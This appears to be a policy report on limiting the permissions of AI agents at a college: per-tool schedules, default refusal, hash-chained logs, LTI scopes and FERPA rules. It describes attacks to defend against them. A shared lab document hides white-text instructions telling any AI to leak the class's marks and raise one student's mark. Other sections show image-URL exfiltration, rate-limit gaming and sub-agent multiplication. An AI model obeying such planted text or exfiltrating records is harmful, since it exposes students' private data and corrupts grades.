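| Tool | Which function the agent may call | get_submission |
| Operation | What it may do with that tool | Read |
| Record set | Which records the call may reach | The signed-in student's own submissions, released marks and instructor comments in Chemistry 110 |
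| Condition | What must be true at the time of the call | The SIS lists the student as enrolled for credit |
| Rate or value limit | How often, how many or how much | 30 calls per student in any 60 minutes |
| Approval | Who must agree, and for how long | None |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | 18 December 2026 |

Tool and operation need separate columns because one tool may perform several operations. A supplier could offer a single "manage submissions" tool that reads, replaces and deletes files. If the college can't switch off deletion, it should ask for a narrower tool.

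The enforcement point needs a trusted source for both the record set and the condition. For example, the student's number should come from her sign-in, not from the model. Software can't enforce a condition such as "the student needs help", because its only source is somebody's judgement.

Limits are also easy to write ambiguously. Suppose the registrar's agent may send "10 transcripts an hour". If the counter resets on the hour, a hijacked agent could send 10 at 9:59 and 10 more at 10:00. "Ten in any 60 minutes" prevents this. With that wording and a revocation time of 15 minutes, the agent could send at most 10 transcripts after the first report of trouble.

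The limit on an agent that handles money can be an amount. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a new credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the thresholds for expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. A college could use the same arrangement for an agent that pays bursaries.

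An entry that says "approval required" should specify how long the approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a system command is permanent for that project or command. The column should also cover what happens when nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing the action if the human supervisor is unreachable. An entry for transcripts might read "a registrar's clerk, for each transcript; refuse after one working day without an answer".

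Dayos, an automation company, used a sensible method to decide which actions needed approval. It scored every type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent, and doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent. But Dayos counts requests for access as fully reversible, and a college shouldn't, because someone who has read a student's file will still know what was in it after the college withdraws their access.

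### Refusal by default and sub-agents

The schedule should end with a rule that denies any call unless a row permits it. Suppliers often add tools to their products, and this rule blocks each new tool until the college writes a row for it. The drug company MSD applies a similar default to agents built into software it buys, limiting each agent to its own supplier's system unless MSD approves wider access. At Larkfield, a new assistant inside the LMS could not access the SIS unless the schedule permitted it.

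The same rule should cover checks that fail for technical reasons. If the enforcement point can't reach the SIS to confirm that Ruth is enrolled, it should refuse the tutor's call and tell her to try later.

Default refusal doesn't protect against a row that is too broad. A call needs only one row to permit it, so if someone adds "read all records in Chemistry 110" at the bottom, the narrower limit on submissions further up no longer has any effect. Whoever approves a new row has to compare it with the existing ones.

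The document also needs a rule for sub-agents. IMDA recommends that agents generally not be able to transfer their authority. Otsuka and colleagues would allow transfers if each one narrows the permissions, as delegation grants do. A ban is simpler, and Larkfield's two agents can work under it. But some products use sub-agents internally, and the college may not be able to turn them off. If it can't, the document should require each sub-agent to have its own identifier in the log, hold only permissions from its parent's schedule, and lose them when the parent's task ends. Each sub-agent's calls should also count towards the parent's limits. Otherwise, an agent that may send 10 transcripts an hour could launch 10 sub-agents and send 100.

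### Logs the agent cannot alter

The enforcement point should write the log, and the agent's account should have no permission to change or delete it. For each call, the log should record the time, the agent, the person it acted for, the tool, the record, the row that permitted the call, anyone who approved it, and the result. It should also record refused calls, because twenty refused requests for other students' records may be the first sign of an attack. The document should name the person who is alerted to a pattern like this.

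The agent's own explanation of what it did can't replace this record. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe its actions.

Booth and colleagues listed tamper-proof logging among the open questions for NIST's project. A common partial solution is to link the entries with hashes:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th log entry, H is a hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so Larkfield should send the latest hash each night to an office that doesn't run the log, such as internal audit. A mismatch would show that someone had rewritten earlier entries, but the college would need a separate copy of the log to recover the originals.

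### Reviews and changes

An access review checks whether the agent still needs its permissions. Once a term, the IT office could send Doyle the schedule, showing how often the agent used the permission in each row. She would confirm the rows she wants to keep, and the others would lapse. If the agent changed no enrolments all term, she would have to explain why it should keep permission to change them. The office should also search for agent credentials that match no identity entry, since these may belong to agents that nobody registered or remembered to retire.

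If people approve the agent's actions, the review should also cover their approvals. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or modify an action and how long they take to decide. A clerk who approves all requests within two seconds probably isn't reading them.

Some changes can't wait for the end of term. IMDA recommends that organisations define what triggers a review, including new models, modified tools, changes in the law and unusual behaviour by the agent. It would give small changes to the instructions a lighter review, and a new model a full one. Larkfield's rules could be:

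| Change | What must happen first |
|---|---|
| Narrower permission or earlier expiry | Nothing; the owner can make it immediately |
| Reworded instructions | IT runs the test requests and records the new hash |
| New model version | IT runs the test requests and a sample of ordinary tasks; the owner approves |
| New tool, wider record set or higher limit | The owner and IT approve a new or amended row, then IT tests it |
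| New purpose, or a first permission to change official records or send them outside the college | The committee that approved the agent reviews it again |

A light review for instructions is reasonable only because the instructions don't control access.

The college can apply the rule for new models only if it hears about them, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice, perhaps two weeks, and to keep the old version available until the tests are finished. Some suppliers won't agree, in which case the college can run the tests every night and deny that agent any permission whose misuse the college couldn't undo.

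### Checking the configuration against the policy

A precise policy has no effect until someone configures the software to enforce it. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports an October survey by Delinea, in which 99.7 per cent of IT and security leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access. Only about 51 per cent said their systems checked access against the policy in real time, and 19 per cent said they could detect in real time when an agent had gone outside its intended scope.

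Credentials also lasted too long. About 58 per cent of organisations could automatically end AI access when a session finished, though not necessarily for every agent, and 42 per cent said that many agent credentials stayed active until an audit. Those organisations relied on reviews to end access, which expiry dates do better.

Delinea sells identity products, so it benefits from a large gap. The survey covered 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees that were using or testing AI. Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody inspected their systems. The figures don't show how small colleges are doing, but vague survey questions can't easily explain a difference as large as the one between 99.7 and 51 per cent, and respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own failings.

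To close the gap, Larkfield can number every row of the schedule and put the same number on the matching rule in the software. A script can then compare the two each night and list any row or rule that has no match. This would catch a permission that an administrator added and forgot to remove.

Matching numbers don't prove that a rule works, so the college also needs test requests. For each row, it should write one request that must succeed and then alter one detail at a time to produce requests that must fail. For the tutor's row on submissions, using invented students, these would be:

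| Request | Column tested | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Student A is signed in, and the tutor fetches her titration lab | All | Succeeds |
| The tutor calls a tool that lists the class | Tool | Fails |
| The tutor tries to delete the lab | Operation | Fails |
| The tutor fetches student B's lab | Record set | Fails |
| The tutor fetches student A's lab after she has withdrawn | Condition | Fails |
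| The tutor makes a 31st call within 60 minutes | Rate limit | Fails |
| The tutor fetches the lab on 19 December | Expiry | Fails |

Each bad request differs from the good one in a single respect, so if one succeeds, IT can tell which column the software isn't enforcing. A row that requires approval needs one more test. Even a schedule of eight rows would need at most 64 requests, which a script could send every night and after every change. If a bad request succeeds, IT should suspend the agent until the cause is found. IT can wait until the next morning to fix a problem that makes a good request fail.

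IMDA likewise advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before they deploy an agent. Its most detailed example comes from City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose internal agent answers questions about the business. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven accounts with different rights against four areas of data, for 28 combinations. They signed in with restricted accounts and moved gradually towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct copies of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the missing parts.

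Conversations like these can reveal leaks that no one would think to put in a table. But when the model refuses a request in a conversation, the agent's permissions may still allow it, and a different wording might get past the model. Larkfield should therefore send its nightly requests directly to the enforcement point, without the model, and use conversations as an additional test before launch and after a change of model.

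Software may soon do some of the translation from policy to settings. Sumsub, an identity verification company, says its customers can give an AI agent their written policy on money laundering and get a fully configured system within minutes, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. This could save a small IT office a good deal of work, provided that a person writes the test requests. An agent that misread the policy could repeat the mistake in its own tests.

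### What current frameworks ask for

A college looking for existing rules to adopt will find many principles but few rules specific enough to copy. Singapore's framework comes closest to providing them. OWASP, a software security non-profit, worked with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners to produce a list of agentic risks based on things that have gone wrong. Two of its ten entries directly concern permissions. OWASP (2025) cites Amazon's assistant Q as an example of "tool misuse", in which an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. Under "identity and privilege abuse", it describes leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

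The following table compares IMDA's recommendations with OWASP's remedies as Aikido summarises them:

| Subject | IMDA | OWASP, as summarised by Aikido |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique, cryptographically verifiable, tied to an accountable party and centrally catalogued | A separate identity for each agent |
| Permissions | Least privilege, limited to a time or session | Short-lived credentials and permissions limited to the task |
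| Tool calls | Strict input formats, and access controls on the tool itself | Validated arguments and a policy check on every call |
| Passing authority on | Generally not allowed | Unlimited delegation between agents listed as an example of abuse |

The two sets of recommendations agree on nearly everything, which suggests that a college can adopt these principles with little risk of choosing the wrong set. Neither can determine which records a tutor at Larkfield should read. IMDA also sets no maximum time for revoking an agent and no interval between access reviews, and presents its measures as practices organisations "should consider". A supplier could therefore truthfully claim to follow the framework and still take a week to revoke a credential.

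NIST may eventually offer something more exact. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. So far, the project has published only a general concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast which students will drop out. If a supplier claims its agent complies with NIST's agent overlay, the college should ask which document it means.

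In April, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the OWASP list and NIST's February concept paper and found both sound in principle but lacking guidance on implementation. NIST's October tenets are more specific about goals, but a college still has to write its own schedule.

### Keeping an exact schedule up to date

Exact rules go out of date faster than vague ones, and this field changes quickly. IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and replaced it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the January text, an agent needed little more than a unique identity, a link to someone accountable, and a record of the capacity in which it acts. Under the May version, the identity also had to be cryptographically verifiable and listed in a central catalogue. If a college had copied the January text into its regulations, they would have been out of date within four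 months, and many colleges take longer than that to amend a regulation.

But IMDA's basic rule, that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, hardly changed between the two versions. Larkfield can separate its lasting rules from the details likely to change. The academic senate would approve a main policy containing those rules, such as default refusal, a named owner and tests for every row. The identity entries and schedules would go in an annex that Doyle and the IT office can amend within the limits of the change table. If a new transcript system arrives in March, they can add a row that week without waiting for the senate.

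For urgent cases, the policy could allow a temporary row that expires after seven days. Doyle would have to approve it, and the row couldn't cover anything that needs committee review. If the same temporary row is needed repeatedly, it probably belongs in the schedule permanently.

Default refusal also makes an outdated schedule easy to spot, while an outdated vague clause can go unnoticed. If the college renames a tool, the agent's calls to it start to fail.

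The objection is strongest for an agent whose work nobody can predict, such as a general browser agent. Booth and colleagues left this problem open. For such an agent, the schedule can set only the outer boundary, for example by excluding the SIS altogether, while a system such as MiniScope or PAuth narrows the permissions for each task. If the college can't write an outer boundary within which it would be comfortable with the agent using every permission, it isn't ready to deploy that agent.

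## Permissions for a tutoring agent

The tutor in Chemistry 110 has three tasks. It explains the course material, sets practice questions, and looks at what a student has already attempted so that its help fits. A permission that serves none of these tasks doesn't belong in its schedule. The clause in the previous section let the tutor read course materials and the student's own work but do nothing else, so practice needs rows of its own:

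| Row | Tool | Operation | Record set | Limit per student in any 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_course_pages | Read | Published Chemistry 110 pages that only staff can edit | 60 calls |
| 2 | get_submission | Read | The signed-in student's own submissions, released marks and instructor comments in Chemistry 110 | 30 calls |
| 3 | get_practice_question | Read | Questions in the Chemistry 110 practice bank, without answers | 20 calls |
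| 4 | check_practice_answer | Check an answer and record the attempt | The signed-in student's practice record | 40 calls |
| 5 | get_practice_record | Read | The signed-in student's practice record | 10 calls |

The remaining columns are the same in every row. The condition is that the student opened the tutor from Chemistry 110 and the SIS lists her as enrolled for credit. No call needs approval, because none changes an official record or contacts another person. Every permission expires on 18 December 2026, and a final rule blocks any other call.

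The limits are guesses about how much a hard-working student would need. Twenty practice questions an hour is one every three minutes, and 40 checks allow two attempts at each. After a month, the institution could check the log to see whether real students need more.

### What the tutor may read

Row 1 excludes pages that students can edit, such as a class wiki, because a student could hide instructions for the agent in one. It also excludes unpublished pages, which might include next week's test.

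Canvas has an even narrower permission, listed in Instructure's *Introduction* to connecting outside applications. It lets an application read only the page where the student opened it, and Instructure currently supports this permission only for assignments and wiki pages. With it, the tutor could explain step 4 of a lab but couldn't answer a question that depends on last month's lecture notes. Larkfield could instead copy the published staff pages into a separate search index each night. The tutor would search the copy and wouldn't need access to course pages in the LMS.

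Row 2 includes marks because students often ask why they lost them. It covers only released marks, so the tutor can't reveal one that the instructor may still change. It omits Ruth's GPA and her marks in other courses because they don't help explain a titration.

The tutor has no access to answer keys. If a key were in the text the model works from, a persistent student could probably get the model to reveal it. For practice questions, fixed code compares the student's answer with the key and returns "right" or "wrong", with a worked solution after the second attempt. This only works for numerical and multiple-choice questions. For graded work, the instructor can publish the marking guide as a course page once every deadline has passed, including extensions. The permission in row 1 then covers it.

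The tutor also uses the practice record in place of memory between sessions. The practice software records which questions Ruth tried and how she did, and the tutor reads that record when she returns. 1EdTech suggests that a tutor may only need to know which concepts require more work, while a counsellor may need a much broader view of the student.

If the model could save notes in its own words, hidden text in one document could cause it to add an instruction to those notes, which it would read again weeks later. The notes might also include whatever Ruth had said about her health or family. Without notes, she has to repeat that she prefers diagrams, which seems a minor inconvenience.

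### What the schedule leaves out

The tutor talks to one student at a time, so it doesn't need the class roster. It also can't send messages for Ruth or read her messages, which may include a request for medical accommodations. If she wants to ask her instructor something, the tutor can suggest wording for her to copy.

It can't post scores either. None of its three tasks requires this, and a wrong score could affect a student's final grade.

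Web search is the hardest of these to give up, because a good video can explain titration better than a page of text. But a search query goes outside the college and could include details from Ruth's work, and the results bring in text written by strangers. With web search, the tutor would have all three properties of Willison's "lethal trifecta". The instructor can add useful videos to the course pages instead.

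### How LTI 1.3 opens the tutor

Many LMSs connect to outside applications through Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI), currently at version 1.3. 1EdTech's *Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI)* describes it as a way for students to use learning software without a separate login for each product. The tutor is the outside application, which LTI calls a "tool", but in this report a tool is a function that an agent can call.

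1EdTech's *LTI Core* describes two kinds of connection. The first, a launch, happens when Ruth clicks the tutor's link in Chemistry 110 and the LMS sends the tutor a signed message through her browser. The message normally includes an identifier for Ruth (in a field called sub), her role as a learner and the course. It doesn't have to include her name or email address, and 1EdTech advises suppliers to build applications that can work with the identifier alone.

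The other kind is a service, in which the tutor's server contacts the LMS directly to read or change data. The server first requests an access token, identifying itself with its client_id, the name the LMS gave it at registration. The LMS returns a token with the scopes it has approved. Ruth's identifier isn't part of this request, so although the tutor has it from the launch, the LMS can identify only the tutor as the requester.

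A launch also includes a deployment identifier, which shows where the college has installed the application. An instructor can install it in one course, or the college can install it in all current and future courses. Larkfield should install it in only one course. If Larkfield later adds other courses, it should check that the LMS ties each token to one deployment, because LTI recommends but doesn't require that applications include the identifier in token requests.

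### The roster and grade permissions

LTI has four scopes for grades, defined in 1EdTech's *Assignment and Grade Services*, and one for the roster, defined in 1EdTech's *Names and Role Provisioning Services*. The full name of each scope is a web address, and these are the endings:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| lti-ags/scope/lineitem | Read, create, change and delete the application's own gradebook columns |
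| lti-ags/scope/lineitem.readonly | Read the settings of those columns |
| lti-ags/scope/result.readonly | Read students' current marks and comments in those columns |
| lti-ags/scope/score | Post scores and comments to those columns |
| lti-nrps/scope/contextmembership.readonly | Read the list of people in the course |

The tutor needs none of the grade scopes. They cover only gradebook columns that belong to the application, and the tutor has no columns because its practice questions are ungraded. The mark for Ruth's titration lab is in a column that belongs to the course, so for row 2 the tutor has to use the LMS's own programming interface.

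An application with scopes that write to the gradebook can do more damage than the scope names suggest. If an application with the score scope sends an update without a score, the LMS should clear the application's earlier score. The LMS also has to accept scores above the maximum. An application with the lineitem scope can delete a whole column.

An administrator could easily grant these scopes by accident. A sample configuration from Instructure requests lineitem, result.readonly and score together, which suits an application that runs graded quizzes. An administrator who copied it for the tutor would grant three permissions the tutor never uses.

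If the instructor later decided to count practice towards the final grade, the tutor's supplier would need the score scope. The instructor should create one column in the LMS, and the practice software should post to it without involving the model. 1EdTech's specification gives an example of this arrangement, in which the application can only post scores to one existing column. Under Larkfield's change rules, the committee that approved the tutor would have to review it again before the change.

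### Narrowing access to the student in the session

Even a read-only scope can cover the whole class. A request made with result.readonly returns every student's result in a gradebook column unless it includes a user_id, which limits the response to one student. The scope doesn't require a user_id, so an enforcement point has to add it. Instructure's *Result* documents the same filter for Canvas.

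Larkfield can use this method for row 2. The model would supply only the assignment's name, and the enforcement point would add the student's identifier from the launch, where hidden text can't change it.

If an LMS sends an anonymous launch, which has no student identifier, the enforcement point should refuse rows 2, 4 and 5. An administrator may also open the course as Ruth. That launch gives Ruth's identifier in the usual field and can give the administrator's in another field, actual_user. If actual_user is present, the enforcement point should refuse to fetch Ruth's records. The field is optional, so Larkfield should ask its LMS supplier whether the LMS always sends it when an administrator opens a course as a student.

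The roster scope can't be narrowed this way, because an application can filter the list by role or link but not by student. To get Ruth's entry, the enforcement point would have to receive all 200 entries and discard 199. According to Instructure's *Privacy implications of installing an LTI 1.3 tool in Canvas*, each entry includes the person's login username, language and role even on the strictest privacy setting. The launch already provides Ruth's identifier and role, so the tutor doesn't need the roster.

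A better design would have the LMS itself limit the tutor to one student's data. 1EdTech (2021) recommends a different OAuth procedure, the authorization code grant, when the data belongs to the learner. The LMS shows Ruth a page in her browser where she can allow the tutor to read her submissions and marks. If she agrees, the LMS issues a token tied to her account. Larkfield would have to check that its LMS can also restrict the token to reading her submissions and marks. Without that restriction, the tutor could do whatever Ruth can, including hand in her work and read her classmates' discussion posts.

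The same framework recommends that tokens last an hour by default. With the 10-minute response from the earlier example, the tutor could keep working for up to 70 minutes after someone reports a problem. Larkfield should ask for five-minute tokens, or for an LMS that can cancel a token before it expires.

### Three tokens in a course of 200 students

Suppose that Chemistry 110 has 200 students and each has handed in 10 assignments, all marked and released. The table compares three tokens the tutor might use, without any enforcement point in front of the LMS:

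| | Instructor's token | Course-wide token | One-student token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Marks with comments | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Roster entries | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer keys | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total records it can read | 4,210 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Marks it can change | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations | Read, edit, delete, send messages | Read | Read |

Replacing the instructor's token with a course-wide one reduces the number of readable records by only 5 per cent, but it removes all ability to change marks. Limiting the token to one student then reduces the remaining readable records by 99.5 per cent.

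The instructor's token is riskier than the table shows, because it would also give the agent access to any other course she teaches. Composio, a company that sells connectors for agents, lists some of what an agent can do through its Canvas connector in *How to integrate Canvas MCP with LlamaIndex*. The agent can list the people in a course, view their details and assign them to groups, none of which a tutoring agent needs to do.

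An enforcement point in front of the course-wide token would also limit the model to Ruth's 20 records. But an intruder who stole the token from the tutor's server could bypass the enforcement point and read all 4,000 records. With one-student tokens, the intruder would get only the records of students using the tutor at the time, which would be 300 records if there were 15 students.

### A hidden instruction in a shared document

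Ruth's titration lab includes notes that her group wrote in a shared document. One of her lab partners has added an instruction in white text for any AI that reads the notes to post the class's titration marks on a course page and raise his own mark to 20. When Ruth asks why she lost marks, the tutor fetches her submission, and the model follows the hidden instruction.

With the instructor's token, the model does everything the lab partner hoped it would. It reads the 200 marks, posts them where the class can see them, and changes his mark. The LMS log records all of these actions under the instructor's name.

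With the course-wide token, the model can still read all 200 marks, but the LMS blocks it from posting them or changing his. The model writes its reply from text that now includes the marks, so Ruth may see them. A more skilful attacker could also get the marks out of the college by telling the model to include an image in its reply, with the marks written into the image's web address. Ruth's browser would send the marks to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

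With the one-student token, the LMS returns only Ruth's mark, which she can already see. The image trick could still send out her own work, so the tutor's page should block images from other sites. The hidden line could still make the tutor explain her mark wrongly, which is harder to prevent because the model has to read the notes to discuss them.

### What FERPA requires

Colleges in the United States that receive federal funding must follow the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). *Under what conditions is prior consent required to disclose information?* (2023), a FERPA regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally requires a college to get a student's signed consent before disclosing identifiable information from her education records. For a younger pupil, a parent gives consent. Asking 200 students to sign a form for every new supplier would be slow, so colleges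 commonly rely on an exception for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest.

An outside company can count as a school official. U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* lists four conditions:

- The company does work for which the college would otherwise use employees.
- The college directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
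- The company uses the information only for the purpose for which it received it, and follows the limits on passing it on.
- The company meets the criteria in the college's annual notice to students about their rights.

The tutor's supplier should meet the first condition easily, since teaching assistants routinely explain marks. Direct control is harder to show if the contract lets the supplier decide what data to collect or how long to keep it. The supplier would have trouble meeting the third condition if it wanted to use Ruth's lab reports to train a product for other customers, because Larkfield disclosed the reports for tutoring.

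The regulation also requires something close to least privilege. A college must use "reasonable methods" to ensure that school officials get only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. If it doesn't use physical or technical controls, it must ensure that its written policy works.

A course-wide token might not break this rule. A college could argue that its supplier has a legitimate interest in all 200 students' work because the tutor may help all of them over a term. But the tutor has no reason to read other students' work while it is answering Ruth. With a one-student token or an enforcement point, Larkfield wouldn't have to rely on the legitimate-interest argument, and its nightly tests would show that the limit works.

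### If the students are children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents control over the data that online services collect from children under 13. It wouldn't normally affect a college chemistry course, but it would matter to a school that gave a similar tutor to 11-year-olds.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, says a school can consent on parents' behalf only if the supplier collects the data for an educational purpose and "for no other commercial purpose". The school's contract should therefore forbid the supplier from using pupils' conversations for advertising or for developing unrelated products.

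The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the existing regulations, and companies had to comply with nearly all of the changes by 22 April 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The FTC left out its proposed provisions on educational technology. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the FTC's explanation that these might conflict with future changes to the FERPA regulations. What schools can consent to therefore still depends on the older guidance. K-12 Dive reports that districts can still consent for parents when the data is used only for education.

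Some schools can't offer a tutor like this. New York City Public Schools has stopped student-facing generative AI through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, except for assistive technology in a disabled student's support plan.

A tutor for schoolchildren should also stick to the subject it teaches. According to AESA, an association of regional education agencies, schools need written parental consent under new federal guidance before pupils take surveys on eight protected topics. A supplier that added a questionnaire about pupils' wellbeing to its tutor could bring the tutor under that rule.

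### Who may read the conversations

An instructor has good reasons to want to read the tutor's conversations. She could catch chemistry errors, find out which topics to reteach, and notice a student in serious difficulty. FERPA would probably allow her to read the conversations, since she has an educational interest in how her students are learning.

But the instructor also marks the students' work. If Ruth knows that her instructor may read every question, she may not ask one that shows she never understood moles. The students who most need a patient tutor could be the least willing to use it.

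Most of the instructor's reasons don't require her to read named conversations. A weekly count of topics is enough for planning her teaching, if each count covers a reasonably large group. She can check the tutor's chemistry by asking it questions as an invented student. LTI makes a similar distinction for mentors, such as parents, who are generally expected to see summaries of a student's progress but not necessarily the student's personal data or submitted work.

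Larkfield could let the instructor open a full conversation when Ruth shares it, for instance to dispute an explanation. 1EdTech's *Submission Review Service* similarly lets an instructor open the graded work behind a single result in the gradebook. If someone reports a threat of serious harm, a designated member of the student support staff could open the relevant conversation without Ruth's agreement. The log should record each time this happens and why.

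The IT office needs the record of tool calls to investigate attacks, but that record doesn't have to include what Ruth typed. Larkfield could keep the conversations separately and delete them after 30 days unless she saves them. This would sometimes destroy evidence of a mistake that nobody had noticed yet, but it would leave less for an intruder to steal.

A college can't promise that nobody else will read a conversation it keeps. FERPA covers records that relate directly to a student and that the college or its supplier maintains, so conversations saved under Ruth's name would probably count, and she could ask to see them. In a school, that right belongs to the parents of a child under 18. The U.S. Department of Education reminded schools in 2026 that they must let parents review all their child's education records, and Deseret News (2026) reports that schools risk losing federal funds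 if they don't comply. A school therefore shouldn't tell a 12-year-old that her chats are secret. The tutor's opening screen should list who can read a conversation and when the school deletes it.

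## Permissions for an administrative agent

The tutor's schedule left out every permission to change an official record. The registrar's agent handles little else, so Larkfield has to sort its work by how easily someone could put a mistake right:

| Kind of work | Example | Credential | Limit in any 60 minutes | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Check whether Ruth has a hold | Token for the one student in an open request | 60 lookups | None |
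| Drafting | Put a transcript request in the queue | The agent's own token, which can only add entries | 60 drafts | None |
| Reversible change | Move a student to another lab section | Single-use token naming the clerk, the student and both sections | 20 changes | The clerk handling the request |
| Irreversible change | Send a transcript | None for the agent; a separate release service holds it | 10 transcripts | A clerk who didn't start the request |

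Some changes are only reversible for a while. If the agent drops a student from a full course, someone else may take her seat within minutes, so dropping a course belongs with the irreversible changes. Moving a student between sections can count as reversible if the student information system holds her old seat for a day.

The schedule for the agent itself is then fairly short:

| Row | Tool | Operation and record set | Condition | Approval |
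|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_mailbox | Read messages in the shared mailbox | Mailbox session | None |
| 2 | log_inquiry | Record a sender's address and type of request | Mailbox session | None |
| 3 | get_status | Read one student's enrolment status, holds (yes or no) and open requests | Request session for that student | None |
| 4 | search_schools | Read the college's list of receiving schools | Request session | None |
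| 5 | submit_request | Add one transcript, drop or withdrawal request to the queue | The student has confirmed that request | None to submit |
| 6 | move_section | Change one student's section within a course | A seat is free, and the SIS holds the old one for 24 hours | Clerk, for each move |

Every row expires with the agent's account on 31 July 2027, and a final rule refuses any other call.

The two sessions keep strangers' text away from student records. In the mailbox session, the model reads email but can only log it. Fixed code then replies to the sender with a link to the request page. The request session starts when a student or clerk signs in on that page, and the email never enters that session.

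No row in the table gives the agent permission to read a transcript. The release service assembles the document, so the agent can have it sent without seeing any grades.

### One transcript request, from sign-in to delivery

*A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article in Biometric Update by Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, follows a hypothetical employee's request to view a dashboard. The article has no test results, but its steps suit a transcript well.

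Ruth signs in with her password and a code from her phone, then asks the agent to send her transcript to Hadley. The sign-in establishes that the request comes from student 20418.

The agent searches the list of schools and finds both Hadley Graduate School and Hadley College of Art, so it asks her which she means. From then on, the software uses the school's number, which stays the same even if the school changes its name. The agent also checks for holds and finds none.

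The page shows Ruth the exact request. She confirms it with a passkey, a sign-in key on her phone that she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. The agent can't do this for her. Her confirmation can also serve as the signed consent that FERPA requires. Software outside the model then creates a record of authority:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | spiffe://larkfield/registrar-agent |
| Person | Student 20418 |
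| Record and recipient | Official transcript, to school 4471 |
| Permitted action | Submit one release request |
| Expiry | 9:40, if unused |
| Shown to the student | The full text of the confirmation page |

The agent submits the request. The queue verifies that the caller is the registrar's agent, compares the submission with the record, accepts it once and returns a tracking number, T-3051.

Suppose the connection fails before the number reaches the agent. It can't tell whether the request exists, so it tries again. The queue's response depends on what arrives:

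| What arrives | Response |
|---|---|
| The same request from the same agent | Return T-3051 and create nothing new |
| A request with a different school | Refuse it until Ruth confirms the change |
| The same request from another program | Refuse it and alert the IT office |

This also prevents the duplicate transcripts that Birch's five-minute token allowed. If Ruth wants a second copy, she confirms again and the software creates a new record.

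Birch approves T-3051. The release service reads the student and the school from the queue entry, not from anything the agent writes. Before it sends the transcript, it checks that Ruth still has no hold and hasn't withdrawn her consent, and that Birch still has authority to approve.

Hadley's system might reject the file even after approval, so the agent checks the status and tells Ruth whether the transcript has arrived. If it can't find out, it should tell her that delivery is unconfirmed and pass the tracking number to the office.

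Differences between token formats can make the log misleading. Birch's token puts the person in the sub field and the agent in act, but WorkOS's delegated tokens reverse the two. If Larkfield bought the WorkOS product without changing its log software, the log would show Ruth acting for the agent.

### Why the agent prepares and another program releases

Separation of duties means that no one party can complete a sensitive action alone. Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of it among their principles in 1975, arguing that a lock with two keys is safer than one with a single key. At Larkfield, the agent can prepare a release but has no credential to send anything. Sending is handled by the release service, which has no model and reads no messages, so hidden text can't manipulate it.

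An intruder who controlled the release service could still send any student's transcript, so the IT office should run it on a separate server from the agent's, under a different administrator. If one administrator managed both, an intruder with that person's password could control both the agent and the release service.

The rule applies to people too. Birch sometimes starts a request himself, for example when a former student phones. If he could also approve it, he could send anyone's record anywhere, so another clerk has to approve the requests he starts.

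An agent that could press its own approve button would make the record of approval worthless. Barring only the agent that prepared the request isn't enough, because other agents can approve things as well. ServiceNow's *Approval assistance AI agent* (2026) describes a product that finds a user's pending approvals and supports approving or rejecting them, including the electronic signature. If Birch used something similar, one agent would prepare the transcript and another would approve it. Larkfield's rule could be:

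> Only a person may approve a release. The approver must confirm each approval with a passkey and must not have started the request.

The passkey is needed because a browser agent could click a button in Birch's open session. The passkey doesn't ensure that he reads the page, so the release service should enforce the recipient and the hourly limit even after he approves.

### Bulk jobs at the start of term

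In the first week of term, the chemistry department opens an extra lab section, and 60 students have to move. Under the normal limit, the moves would take more than two hours, and Birch would have to approve all 60. If the limit and the approvals were removed for all of September to speed this up, the agent could move any student at the college for a month.

Doyle can approve the job instead. She reviews a list of the 60 students, and the software stores a hash of it so that nobody can add another student. The permission allows one move per student, from one named section to another, and ends at 17:00 or when the list is finished. The agent moves five students, then waits for Birch to check them before moving the rest. The SIS keeps a record of each student's old section so that the office can reverse the later moves.

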